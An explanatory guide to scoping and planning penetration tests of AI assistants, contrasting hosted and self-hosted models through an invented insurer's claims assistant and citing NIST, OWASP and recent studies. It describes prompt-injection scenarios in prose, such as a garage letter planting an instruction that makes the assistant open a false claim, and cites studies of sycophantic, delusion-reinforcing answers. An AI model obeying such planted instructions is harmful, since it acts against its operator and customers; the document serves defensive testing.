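# Planning a Penetration Test of an AI Model: Commercial Services or Locally Hosted Models as Targets

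## What is a penetration test of an AI model, and where can the model run?

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system lets testers attack it, within agreed limits, to learn what a hostile outsider or insider could do. A penetration test of an AI model targets a language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) and the software around it. The testers try to show that an attacker with specified abilities can cause a specified kind of harm.

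A hosted commercial model runs on the servers of the company that offers it, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API) that their own software calls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Whoever downloads them can run the model on machines they control, which makes it a self-hosted, or local, model. A company can build much the same product on either kind of model, but the choice affects what a tester can attack and how much a result proves.

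### The conventional penetration test

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Assessors often carry out real attacks on real systems and data. In most tests, they look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access together than any one would alone, such as a guessable password on one machine and a file permission set too loosely on another. A vulnerability scanner only lists weaknesses that may exist, whereas a penetration tester exploits a weakness to confirm it. The test can also show how skilled an attacker would have to be and whether the defenders would notice the attack.

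In their scheme, every security assessment has a planning phase, an execution phase and an analysis phase, in which the assessors look for root causes, recommend fixes and write the final report. A penetration test is divided further into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the parties set goals and rules and management gives its approval, but testing has not yet begun. During discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare it with known vulnerabilities. They then attack, and because each foothold tends to reveal more of the system, they alternate between attack and discovery. Reporting continues throughout the test.

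A penetration tester differs from an intruder largely by having a document called the rules of engagement. An organisation's own policies usually forbid the things a penetration tester does, so the document has to permit them before the test starts. Within its limits, the team needs no further permission. Scarfone and colleagues offer a template that covers the purpose and scope, the people and the schedule, the systems that testers may attack and an "exclude list" of those they may not, the handling of data, and the reports due. It also covers incidents, such as whether testers stop if they come across a real intruder, and who can let them start again. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign the document.

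The guide warns that even experienced testers may damage a system, so it suggests considering testing a copy of the system, with invented personal data, where a test could expose real personal data. Testers also work under a time limit that attackers may not have.

### What a language model changes

The example from here on is an invented insurer with an assistant on its website. The assistant uses a store of documents to answer questions about policies, reads the logged-in customer's file, and can open a claim but not approve one.

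Much of this is ordinary software, and a conventional tester would know to check whether one customer can log in as another or whether the claims database accepts requests from strangers. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that any test of an AI system should include such checks, because an attacker will use the weakest link whether or not it involves AI. They draw on a review of 99 papers on attacking AI systems and 69 on attacking conventional ones. All of the AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. However, none of the AI papers reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that a conventional team does first.

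The model adds ways to fail that involve no break-in. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that her policy covers flood damage when it does not, and she could be ruined financially. An attacker might also plant a sentence in a stored document that causes the assistant to open a false claim. This is prompt injection, and here it uses only a permission that the insurer gave the assistant. "Penetration" in such a test therefore means the violation of a stated objective, whether or not anyone has entered a system. Sinha and colleagues also include harm to users' mental health. They want psychologists or sociologists consulted on this because conventional security work focuses mainly on harm to organisations.

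A model can also give different answers to the same question, and an attack may work once in twenty identical attempts. One success shows that the failure can occur, but one failed attempt shows very little. Testers therefore report the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the defined failure occurred. Sinha and colleagues recommend designing the test for this variation from the start, with randomised trials and varied conditions.

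AI models are also harder to repair than conventional software. A programmer can often fix a conventional vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Some conventional vulnerabilities can't be fully fixed either, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The industry patches the specific Spectre attacks it knows of and adds further defences around the flaw, and Sinha and colleagues expect it to treat AI models in much the same way.

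Sinha and colleagues reject the view that AI testing should develop separately from computer security. As they describe it, this view holds that AI differs in kind from other software and should have its own channels for disclosing vulnerabilities and its own reward schemes for finding them. It also holds that the habits of the older field would impose the wrong structure at a time of fast change. For the insurer, the case for a joint approach looks stronger, since a single attack on the assistant could easily pass through the document store, the model and the claims system. But the other side has a point about who defines harm. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, borrows the signed document from conventional security but warns that rules written by a security team alone can leave out the people who know when an answer hurts somebody.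 At the insurer, those people are the claims handlers.

### Red teaming, benchmarks and field tests

People often use "penetration test" and "red teaming" interchangeably. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces red teaming to military war games in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises that imitate an attacker against a specific target. In AI, many people now use it more loosely for any attempt to get unwanted output from a model. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the practice lacks a coherent theory but mostly aims to cover a system's whole "harm surface". A penetration test has a narrower aim. The insurer might test whether a customer with an ordinary account can get at another customer's file, but not whether the model produces offensive jokes. CSET says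 red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and the same is true of a penetration test.

Benchmark testing scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. NIST opened a programme of this sort in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a sealed-off environment in which volunteers' models are tested on unseen data, which lowers the risk that the questions were in a model's training data. Field testing involves observing ordinary people as they use a system for their own purposes.

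A NIST pilot shows how much these methods can differ when applied to the same product. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST ran through three protocols. NIST used model testing to check whether an application had the required capabilities and guardrails, red teaming to see whether someone could induce it to fail, and field testing to find out what people are exposed to in regular use.

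The meal-planning scenario makes the difference concrete. The model test consisted of eight scripted prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one in which the user mentions having nut allergies and one that asks for a version for a coeliac patient. The red teamers had instructions to make the application suggest forbidden ingredients, or to make it withhold food advice it ought to give. The field testers simply planned a meal around their own diets. In the report, NIST (2025) gives example scores for the validity and reliability of three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

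| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Attackers produced the worst score only for the travel planner. The meal planner did worst on the script, and the television application did worst with ordinary users. These are not security scores, and NIST warns against comparing one application with another. Even within a row, some of the gap may come from the method, because the model-testing figures rest on annotators' judgements alone, while the other two also include testers' questionnaire answers. Still, someone planning a test could not have predicted the results in one column from those in another. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* reports that 51 red teamers took part between December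 2024 and January 2025, and that NIST did not design their work to mimic real-world use. If testers break the insurer's assistant in 5% of their attempts, that figure does not measure how many of its customers will get a bad answer.

In the pilot, NIST counts a guardrail as violated when the application either releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so an assistant that refuses to tell a customer her own excess has also failed. Failures can be hard to recognise. In the first, uncalibrated round of judgements, annotators answered the question about violations 741 times, and in 111 of those answers they could not tell whether there had been one.

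NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft for public comment, continues the idea of combining methods. It explains how an organisation can build an assessment from several kinds of test to suit its own objectives. In September 2026, NIST also published a planning manual for evaluations in the style of the pilot.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

The model is only one part of the insurer's assistant. Suppose a customer types, "Does my policy cover hail damage to my car? If so, please open a claim."

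1. The application, which is ordinary software, checks who has logged in and receives the question.
2. It fetches passages about hail from the document store, along with the customer's file.
3. It puts these together with the system prompt, the insurer's standing instructions to the model ("answer only from the documents provided", for example), and with the earlier conversation. The result is one long text. Markers show where each part begins, but only training, and no hard barrier, gives the insurer's instructions precedence over a sentence in a document. Prompt injection exploits that.
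4. A filter, often a second and smaller model, may screen the text and block it.
5. The model's weights turn the text into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.
6. The sampling software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and goes back to step 5, until the answer is complete.
7. If the output is a request to use a tool, such as "open a claim for this customer", the application's code decides whether to carry it out and feeds the result back to the model.
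8. Another filter may check the answer before the customer sees it.

Step 6 is the main source of the variation between runs. If token i has the score z_i, a common rule gives it the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T, the temperature, is a setting. With just two candidates, scored 2 and 0, the lower one comes up about 12% of the time at T = 1 and about 2% of the time at T = 0.5. If the likelier token begins a refusal and the other begins a compliant answer, that one draw can decide whether an attack succeeds.

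### Who controls each step

In the hosted version, the insurer's application sends the assembled text from step 3 to the provider's API and gets text back. In the self-hosted version, the insurer downloads an open-weight model and runs steps 4 to 6 on its own machines. A typical division looks like this:

| Part | Hosted commercial model | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Application and login | Insurer | Insurer |
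| Documents and customer files | Insurer, though the passages in use travel to the provider | Insurer |
| System prompt | Insurer; the provider may add instructions of its own | Insurer |
| Filters | Provider's, plus any the insurer adds | Only those the insurer installs |
| Weights | Provider; the insurer picks from the versions on offer | Insurer holds a copy and can keep, alter or replace it |
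| Sampling | Provider runs it; the insurer may adjust some settings | Insurer |
| Tools | Insurer, plus any the provider builds in | Insurer |
| Monitoring of use | Provider and insurer | Insurer |

Several rows of the table hardly differ between the two targets. The login, the document store and the code that opens a claim belong to the insurer either way, and a flaw in that code exists whichever model the insurer uses. The differences are in the middle rows. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so a downloaded model keeps that safeguard but doesn't include the provider's filters or account monitoring. With a local model, the insurer can run the same attacks with its own filter on and off, a comparison that CSET suggests for any exercise meant to test guardrails. With the hosted model, it normally can't switch off the provider's filter, so when an attack fails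 it may not learn whether the filter or the model stopped it. How much a tester can see of each target, from only inputs and outputs to the weights themselves, is a separate planning question.

Scarfone and colleagues described an older form of this problem in 2008. When testers work across a third party's network, they wrote, the testers and their client may not know or control the security features that interfere with the test, and if the client's systems sit on that network, its owner usually has to consent in writing. An insurer testing a hosted model is in much the same position. For AI systems, *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends that the signed document also record the model version, the date of access, the provider and interface, the filters, the connected tools and the sampling settings. The insurer can record all of these for its local model, but for the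 hosted one it may have to write "not disclosed" for some. The essay advises recording each such gap as a limitation of the test rather than filling it with an assumption.

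## What exactly is being tested?

The rules of engagement have to name a target, and a product name such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is too vague. Each name covers several models and several ways of accessing them, and the company can change the software around a model without changing the name.

### Three layers under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts what a provider can change after release into three layers. The model layer consists of the weights, which a provider may retrain or store less precisely. The system layer is what the provider adds around the weights: system prompts, the classifiers that screen text, retrieval (the search that fetches documents), tools, and routing, which decides which of several models handles a request. The surface layer is how users reach the model, since much the same model may be available through a consumer app, an API or a cloud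 company that resells it.

At the model layer, a snapshot name refers to one fixed version, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. "GPT-5" is less specific than either because it refers to a whole product line. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine exposed dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list of the snapshots their aliases currently pointed to. Seven also ran a consumer chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. A tester who attacks the app can therefore record only the name shown in its model menu.

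Even an exact snapshot name doesn't specify the other two layers. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. The hosting companies Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it stores the weights, so a customer can't tell whether the two are running the same thing.

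### How much the surface matters

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares results from identical prompts sent through the API and the chat interface of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. The researchers switched off memory and, where they could, web search and other tools, and they submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference could change a buyer's choice of model. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower through the chat interface (90.8% to 93.9%).

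They then tried to reproduce the interface's behaviour through the API. Approximate copies of the app's system prompt circulate publicly for five of the systems, so they added those to the API calls. The average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference to accuracy. Outsiders can't see what causes the rest of the gap. The app may run a different snapshot of the model, as the companies don't generally reveal which one it uses.

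A tester can't apply a fixed correction for the difference between the API and the chat interface either, because its direction varies. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran long conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Graders scored ChatGPT-4o nearly twice as high for bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse in the chat interface. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, presented four assistants with quarrels told from each side in turn. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties of blame in 43% of cases on its website and 82.3% through its API, although consumer interfaces were generally more flattering. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a version of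 Grok consistently scored a pseudo-scientific claim 75 through the API, but its scores dropped to zeros on the web.

None of these studies measured attacks, so they don't show how large the difference is for prompt injection. Still, they give testers good reason not to report a result from one surface as if it applied to another.

The insurer's customers reach the model through the insurer's own website, rather than through either of the surfaces in these studies. An attack on the provider's consumer app would face that app's instructions and filters, and would not reach the insurer's documents or claims tool.

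### A dispute about voting deadlines

Just before the US midterm elections, there was a public disagreement about what exactly a test of chatbots had tested. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on the test, which covered seven chatbots and was done for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could make someone miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

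A spokesman for Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had done part of the work through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found the results comparable.

The objection has some merit. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes safeguards that belong to the Claude.ai website, including a system prompt with instructions on political neutrality, a banner that sends people with voting questions to a nonpartisan information service, and web search. With search enabled, two Claude models used it for 92% and 95% of a set of test questions about the midterms.

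The apps were also changing that month. According to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026), Anthropic announced on 14 October that Claude would soon draw voting answers from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects information from election officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that a similar addition to ChatGPT was live in the US by 20 October. "Claude in October" could therefore mean the API, or the app before or after it began using the new data.

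But if the web answers were comparable, the safeguards did little for these questions, and the objection is much weaker. To show that the answers were comparable, the testers would need to ask the same questions on both interfaces, record whether search was on, and collect samples before and after any change to the app. They would also have to decide whether the banner counts as part of the answer. Wang and colleagues found that the chat interfaces did worse than the APIs, but this doesn't settle the question because they had switched off web search, which is probably the component that helps most with a deadline.

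AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) described a workshop that queried five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP noted that querying a model through an API is not exactly how people use chatbots.

### The target record

A target record lists the facts that identify what the testers attack. They fill it in before the test, attach it to the rules of engagement and correct it if anything changes. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a guide by the security practitioner devansh, lists many of the record's fields as questions for the client, such as who controls the documents that go into the store and whether testers can query the model directly or only through the application.

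The last four fields apply mainly to a self-hosted model. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. Numerical precision is roughly the number of bits used to store each weight. The serving software loads the weights and runs the model. The chat template is the pattern of markers that separates the insurer's instructions from the customer's words.

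| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Provider | Someone repeats the test at another company that serves the same model with different filters, and gets a different result. |
| Surface | Readers take a result from the API for a result about the app. |
| Snapshot name | Nobody can tell later which version failed, or whether a newer one behaves differently. |
| Date | Nobody can match the result to changes that the provider made under the same name. |
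| System prompt | The insurer can't tell whether its own instructions helped to cause the failure. |
| Filters | The report credits the model with resisting an attack that a filter blocked. |
| Retrieval data | A planted document stops working because the search no longer fetches it, and the insurer believes it has fixed the flaw. |
| Memory | Text left over from one trial affects the next, or a failure depends on earlier turns that nobody kept. |
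| Tools and permissions | The report can't say whether an injected instruction could have done any damage. |
| User role | Testers report a leak when the account was entitled to see the file, or overlook one because they used a staff account. |
| Language | The insurer assumes that a filter tested in English also works in Spanish. |
| Sampling settings | A second team uses another temperature and can't reproduce the success rate. |
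| Weight-file hash | Someone has replaced or retrained the file under the same name. |
| Numerical precision | The insurer tests one compressed copy of the model and puts another into service. |
| Serving software | An upgrade changes a default setting, and the change looks like a change in the model. |
| Chat template | With the wrong markers, the model may confuse instructions with customer text, and the test measures a set-up error. |

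*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that most testing of AI models is still limited to English, so language needs its own row.

Where the provider does not disclose a component, the tester should write "unknown", since a reader could take an empty cell to mean "none". Sometimes only part of the answer is public. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* gives one version of the core system prompt for current models in the Claude apps. That version applies to some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use versions that the company doesn't publish. Someone testing the app with web search on would therefore have to write "unknown". Updates to the app's prompt don't apply to the API.

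For the insurer's assistant, the completed record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Built on a hosted model | Built on a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Company A, directly | The insurer; Company B published the weights |
| Surface | Insurer's website, which calls A's API | Insurer's website, which calls the insurer's own server |
| Snapshot name | Dated name, sent with every call | Release name and number |
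| Date | 7–18 December 2026, with a time for each trial | Same |
| System prompt | Insurer's version 14, attached; A's additions unknown | Insurer's version 14, attached; nothing else |
| Filters | Insurer's input filter, version 3; A's filters unknown | Insurer's input filter, version 3; no others |
| Retrieval data | Copy of the document store from 4 December, invented customer files, three planted documents | Same |
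| Memory | Current conversation only, cleared after each trial | Same |
| Tools and permissions | Can read the logged-in customer's file and open a claim; can't approve one; A's built-in tools off | Can read the logged-in customer's file and open a claim; can't approve one |
| User role | Customer with one motor policy | Same |
| Language | English and Spanish | Same |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3; other settings unknown | Temperature 0.3; full settings file attached |
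| Weight-file hash | Unknown | Attached |
| Numerical precision | Unknown | 8-bit |
| Serving software | Unknown | Program and version number |
| Chat template | Unknown | File supplied with the weights, unaltered |

Seven of the sixteen rows for the hosted version contain an "unknown". The self-hosted version has none, though partly because the record doesn't cover training data, which Company B may never have disclosed. The rows that the insurer controls are the same in both columns. If they weren't, a comparison of the two models could instead measure the difference between two document stores.

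### The model alone or the whole system?

The testers could send prompts straight to the model, or they could attack the assistant through the interface a customer would use. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has focused too much on flaws in models and neglected how models, users and their surroundings interact. They want red teaming at both a "macro" level, which covers the whole system from the first idea to its retirement, and a "micro" level, which covers the model.

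Writing from a security perspective, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that testers have to observe the model at work inside the system as well as its isolated output. In their hypothetical example, an assistant sorts alerts for a company's network security team. An attacker plants an instruction in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant marks a serious incident as minor, so no analyst hears of it. The weakness might be in the model, but it might also be in how the software assembles the prompt, the retrieval, the tools' permissions, or how much the assistant may decide without a person.

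Sinha and colleagues add that individually safe components can be unsafe in combination, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the risk. Suppose the insurer's model, on its own, obeys a planted instruction in 30 of 100 trials. If the claims software asks the customer to confirm before it opens a claim, very few false claims may get through, and the 30% figure would overstate the danger. Or suppose the model resists all 100 attempts, but the document search gives the model other customers' letters. A test of the model alone would miss that leak.

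There are still good reasons to test the model by itself. An API gives testers more control over the settings and lets them run many more trials than they could by typing into a website. If the whole assistant fails, trials on the bare model help locate the fault. The results may also serve as a warning for other products built on the same snapshot. Wang and colleagues have doubts about applying API scores to chatbots, but they still regard API tests as useful evidence about a model under controlled conditions.

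The insurer's main result should come from testing the complete assistant, because that is what its customers and attackers will use. Tests of the bare model can then help explain the failures. Majumdar and colleagues would go further and have a red team first ask whether a problem needs AI at all. They think testing something already built misses much of the point. That is a fair demand to make of the insurer's management, but a tester who arrives in December to attack a finished assistant can't do much about it.

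### Can the insurer leave the provider's model out?

A client might still want to exclude the hosted model because the provider already secures it. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a guide from a firm that carries out such tests, explains that established providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic take responsibility for securing their API endpoints and external network and, to some extent, for data privacy. That is a good reason for the insurer's testers not to test the provider's servers.

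They still can't ignore the model's behaviour. If a planted sentence in the insurer's document store makes the assistant open a false claim, the provider's servers may be working as intended. The provider didn't choose the documents or give the assistant permission to open claims. Schellman also leaves several jobs with the client, including protecting the API keys, handling the model's output safely and monitoring use, at least to avoid a huge bill. Among common scoping mistakes, devansh lists "You're using OpenAI's API, so you assume it's secure", and mentions clients who put personal data into prompts and act on the model's output without validating it.

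The provider's own safety tests can't replace a test of the insurer's assistant, because the provider won't have tested its model with this insurer's instructions, documents and claims tool. It is also hard to tell whether the provider's published results apply to the model the insurer is using. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of their nine providers published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic identified the model it had evaluated as a fixed snapshot that customers could call, and some of its figures came from several internal snapshots. An outsider couldn't confirm for any of the nine that the model answering an API call was the one in the safety report. The published results can still help the insurer choose a model and decide which attacks to try first.

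The insurer can put the provider's servers on the exclude list and keep the model's behaviour in scope. Testers would then send their inputs through the assistant, as a customer would. If the model fails, the insurer can't repair the weights, but it can restrict the assistant's permissions, add its own filter or choose another model.

With a self-hosted model, the insurer has no provider to rely on and must secure access to the model. If the insurer has trained the model further on its own data, Schellman advises testers to examine that data, the risk that it leaks, and the model's resistance to targeted attacks. Schellman uses "self-hosted" loosely, to include open models that a client runs on Amazon's or Google's machines through Bedrock or Model Garden. For a model hosted this way, the insurer should enter Amazon or Google as the provider and find out which of the remaining fields that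 company will disclose.

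## How do the system's functions and intended uses become test objectives?

A target record identifies what the testers will attack, but they also need to know what they are trying to make it do. "See what you can break" is a poor instruction because the testers could report after two weeks that the assistant can be made to insult a customer and quote the wrong excess, and nobody would have agreed in advance whether either problem should delay the launch.

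### Start with the decision and its owner

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends identifying the decision the evidence will support before working out how to break the model, and naming the person responsible for that decision in the plan. Otherwise a test can produce a persuasive report that nobody has to act on. The decision also affects what evidence is useful. An agency considering a small pilot needs to know whether the system protects certain information under plausible misuse. A procurement team wants to know whether a vendor's claims about its safeguards hold up in an independent test. Researchers may just be looking for unfamiliar failures to turn into a benchmark later.

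Suppose the insurer wants to open its assistant to all customers in February, and the head of claims has the final say. She can launch as planned, launch with the claims tool switched off, or postpone. These options give the testers some direction, because false claims would be a reason to switch off the tool and a leak of customers' files would be a reason to postpone. If she would launch as planned regardless of what they found, the insurer could save the cost of the test.

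Recent NIST drafts also start with objectives. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft guide whose first part covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, and NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework builds the whole assessment from the organisation's own objectives. Without that starting point, a risk specialist discussing TEVV-Athlon in Corporate Compliance Insights warns, the questions in a familiar framework can turn into checkboxes, and an organisation can get very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

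### List what the assistant does and for whom

The insurer's assistant answers questions about policies, searches the document store, reads the logged-in customer's file and opens claims. When it opens a claim, it also writes a short summary for the claims handler. A product description might omit this function, but it belongs on the list because the handler will rely on the summary.

The intended users are therefore customers and claims handlers. Other people can influence the assistant without using it. Repair garages, for example, send letters that the insurer scans into the document store.

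For each function, the insurer writes down the intended use and the misuse it can foresee. Customers should be able to find out what their policies cover, but a customer might try to get a written promise from the assistant to use in a dispute. A garage might plant an instruction in a letter so that the assistant opens a claim for repairs nobody needs. The insurer also lists honest mistakes, such as a customer assuming that an answer about her motor policy applies to her home insurance.

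Allahbakhsh and colleagues also recommend recording how much authority the AI has, including what it can do directly, what it can recommend or suppress, which records it can change, and what people are likely to accept from it. They warn that human review is a weaker safeguard when the reviewer relies mainly on the AI's output. The insurer's assistant can't approve a claim, but a busy handler may approve one based on its summary.

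Majumdar and colleagues suggest holding a pre-mortem before development begins. Participants imagine that the project has failed and work out why. Failures can begin with decisions made long before anyone writes code. At the insurer, one such decision might have been to keep customers' letters in the same store as the policy booklets. December is late for a pre-mortem, but an hour with the complaints staff would still be a quick way to add to the list of misuses.

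### A definition of penetration

Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed a definition in July 2026 that connects these lists to a test. In their sense, penetration is feasibly inducing AI-governed behaviour that violates an operational objective under an explicit threat model. The terms work as follows:

- An operational objective is an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve both in normal use and under attack.
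- AI-governed behaviour is anything that a learned model materially shapes. A request to open a claim counts, and so does a summary that a person acts on.
- The threat model states who the attacker is and what they can reach. An attack is feasible if that attacker could carry it out. Altering the model's weights is feasible for someone who has broken into the server that stores them, but not for a customer with a web browser.
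- "Inducing" means that the attacker has to cause the behaviour. If the assistant makes a mistake without anyone's interference, that isn't penetration.

A false claim caused by a sentence in a garage's letter therefore counts as a successful attack, even though nobody has broken into the system. The definition also keeps testers from counting every strange answer as a successful attack.

The paper makes a conceptual argument using a hypothetical example and reports no tests of real systems, so the definition is best judged by how sensibly it classifies cases.

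### From an objective to a measurable failure

In the first of the workflow's six steps, the organisation defines objectives that are specific enough to test. One example is "The assistant never shows one customer's file to another customer", which a tester can check by logging in as one invented customer and trying to get another's details. "The assistant is safe" is too vague, since two testers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the assistant had failed. An objective can also be a threshold, such as answering at least 98% of a set of policy questions correctly while a hostile letter is in the document store.

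The second step is to map the AI-controlled behaviour that affects each objective. The insurer's ordinary software fetches the logged-in customer's file, so the model does not control whose file it gets. But the document search might return a letter about somebody else, and the model then determines how much of that letter the customer sees. The map should also include any software that might block a bad answer and any person who might act on one.

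Third, the testers identify how an attacker could influence that behaviour. A customer can type questions, a garage can send letters, and staff may be able to edit the policy documents. Sinha and colleagues want the threat model to be as specific as possible and the test to keep to it. They complain that AI red teams often ignore easier routes to the same goal, or invent attackers without evidence that they exist. For example, if a stranger can get a customer's address from the insurer's call centre by giving her date of birth, the insurer has a bigger problem than an elaborate attack on the assistant.

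In the fourth step, testers turn each objective into failure criteria. For the objective about customers' files, they could put a unique made-up phrase in each invented file and search every answer for these phrases. OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of a free online guide from a community that specialises in software security, recommends pairing attacks with automatic checks like this where possible. A text search would miss a paraphrase, though, so someone also has to read at least a sample of the answers.

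The insurer must also decide where the failure occurs. Suppose the search returns another customer's letter but the model declines to repeat it. The assistant passes if only the on-screen output counts. OWASP would still fail the search component, because it handed over data that the user had no right to. The insurer should adopt both criteria, because the model may not decline every time.

Identifying some failures requires judgement, such as deciding whether an answer amounts to a promise of cover. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends writing down the scoring rule before anyone sees results, including how judges are trained and how they settle disagreements. It argues that words like "unsafe" and "concerning" are conclusions and can't define what to measure. Software may not solve this problem. Of the 18 tools for testing AI models that CSET surveyed, more than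 half used another AI model to score the answers, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were.

In the fifth step, the testers run scenarios. Each specifies the attacker's abilities, the system's starting state, the manipulation, and the behaviour that would count as a failure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues begin with a baseline run without the attack. If the assistant opens an unwanted claim when the store contains no hostile letter, the failure has another cause. The testers then repeat each scenario because the model's behaviour varies between runs.

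The last step is the report, which must connect what the attacker did to the objective that failed. A useful finding (with invented numbers) would be: "An outside garage with no login can make the assistant open a claim the customer didn't request. This happened in 12 of 100 trials with the planted letter and in none of 100 without it." "The model was fooled" would be too vague. The report should also give the test conditions, the likely consequences and a remedy.

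For the insurer, the first four steps might produce this table:

| Function | Objective | Attacker | Measurable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the customer's file | The assistant never shows one customer's file to another customer | Customer with an ordinary account | Any detail from invented customer B's file appears on customer A's screen |
| Searching documents | A search never returns a letter about another customer | Customer with an ordinary account | The search log contains a passage from such a letter, whether or not the assistant repeats it |
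| Opening a claim | The assistant opens a claim only if the logged-in customer has asked for one | Garage that can send a letter but has no login | A new claim appears after a scripted conversation in which the customer didn't ask for one |
| Summarising a claim | The summary gives the date of damage that the customer entered on the form | Customer whose damage happened before the policy began | The date in the summary differs from the date on the form |
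| Answering questions | The assistant never promises cover that the policy excludes | Customer who wants a written promise for a dispute | Two claims handlers, judging separately, agree that the answer promises excluded cover |

The rule that the assistant can't approve claims needs a different kind of test. OWASP advises testers to send requests straight to the software that controls the tools, without going through the model. If the only barrier is a line in the system prompt, prompt injection may get past it, so the insurer's claims software should itself reject a request to approve a claim.

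### Five possible outcomes

Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes. The examples in the table all concern the objective about opening claims:

| Outcome | What the testers found | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack causes behaviour that violates an objective, repeatedly or often enough to matter | A garage's letter makes the assistant open unwanted claims |
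| Conditional penetration | The attack works only under particular settings, permissions or circumstances | The letter works only when the insurer's input filter is off |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The attacker changes the behaviour, but no objective fails | The assistant offers to open a claim, but waits for the customer to ask |
| Non-security model failure | The assistant behaves wrongly, but the testers can't establish a feasible attack | It sometimes opens a claim when a customer only asks how to make one |
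| No observed penetration | The scenarios that the testers ran produced no violation | None of the letters has any effect |

The outcomes call for different responses. The insurer has to deal with a confirmed penetration, whereas a susceptibility may require monitoring, further tests or a reduction in the assistant's authority. A non-security failure may go to the people responsible for the model's quality.

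"Confirmed" and "conditional" attacks are hard to distinguish, since every attack depends on some settings. The insurer could reserve "confirmed" for attacks that work on the exact configuration it plans to launch. An attack that needs the filter off would be conditional, but still worth fixing if the filter sometimes fails.

A confirmed penetration also doesn't settle whether the insurer can launch. OWASP says a test fails if the harm is too severe given how likely the attack is, after allowing for alerts and a quick response that would limit the damage. By that standard, the head of claims might accept a few false claims if handlers reliably catch them before paying them. Ideally, the testers would report the outcome and she would record separately whether she accepts the risk. If the testers combined the two judgements, a reader might not learn that the attack had worked. OWASP adds that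 a rare failure with serious consequences shouldn't be dismissed just because it was seldom observed.

### Use OWASP and ATLAS to look for gaps

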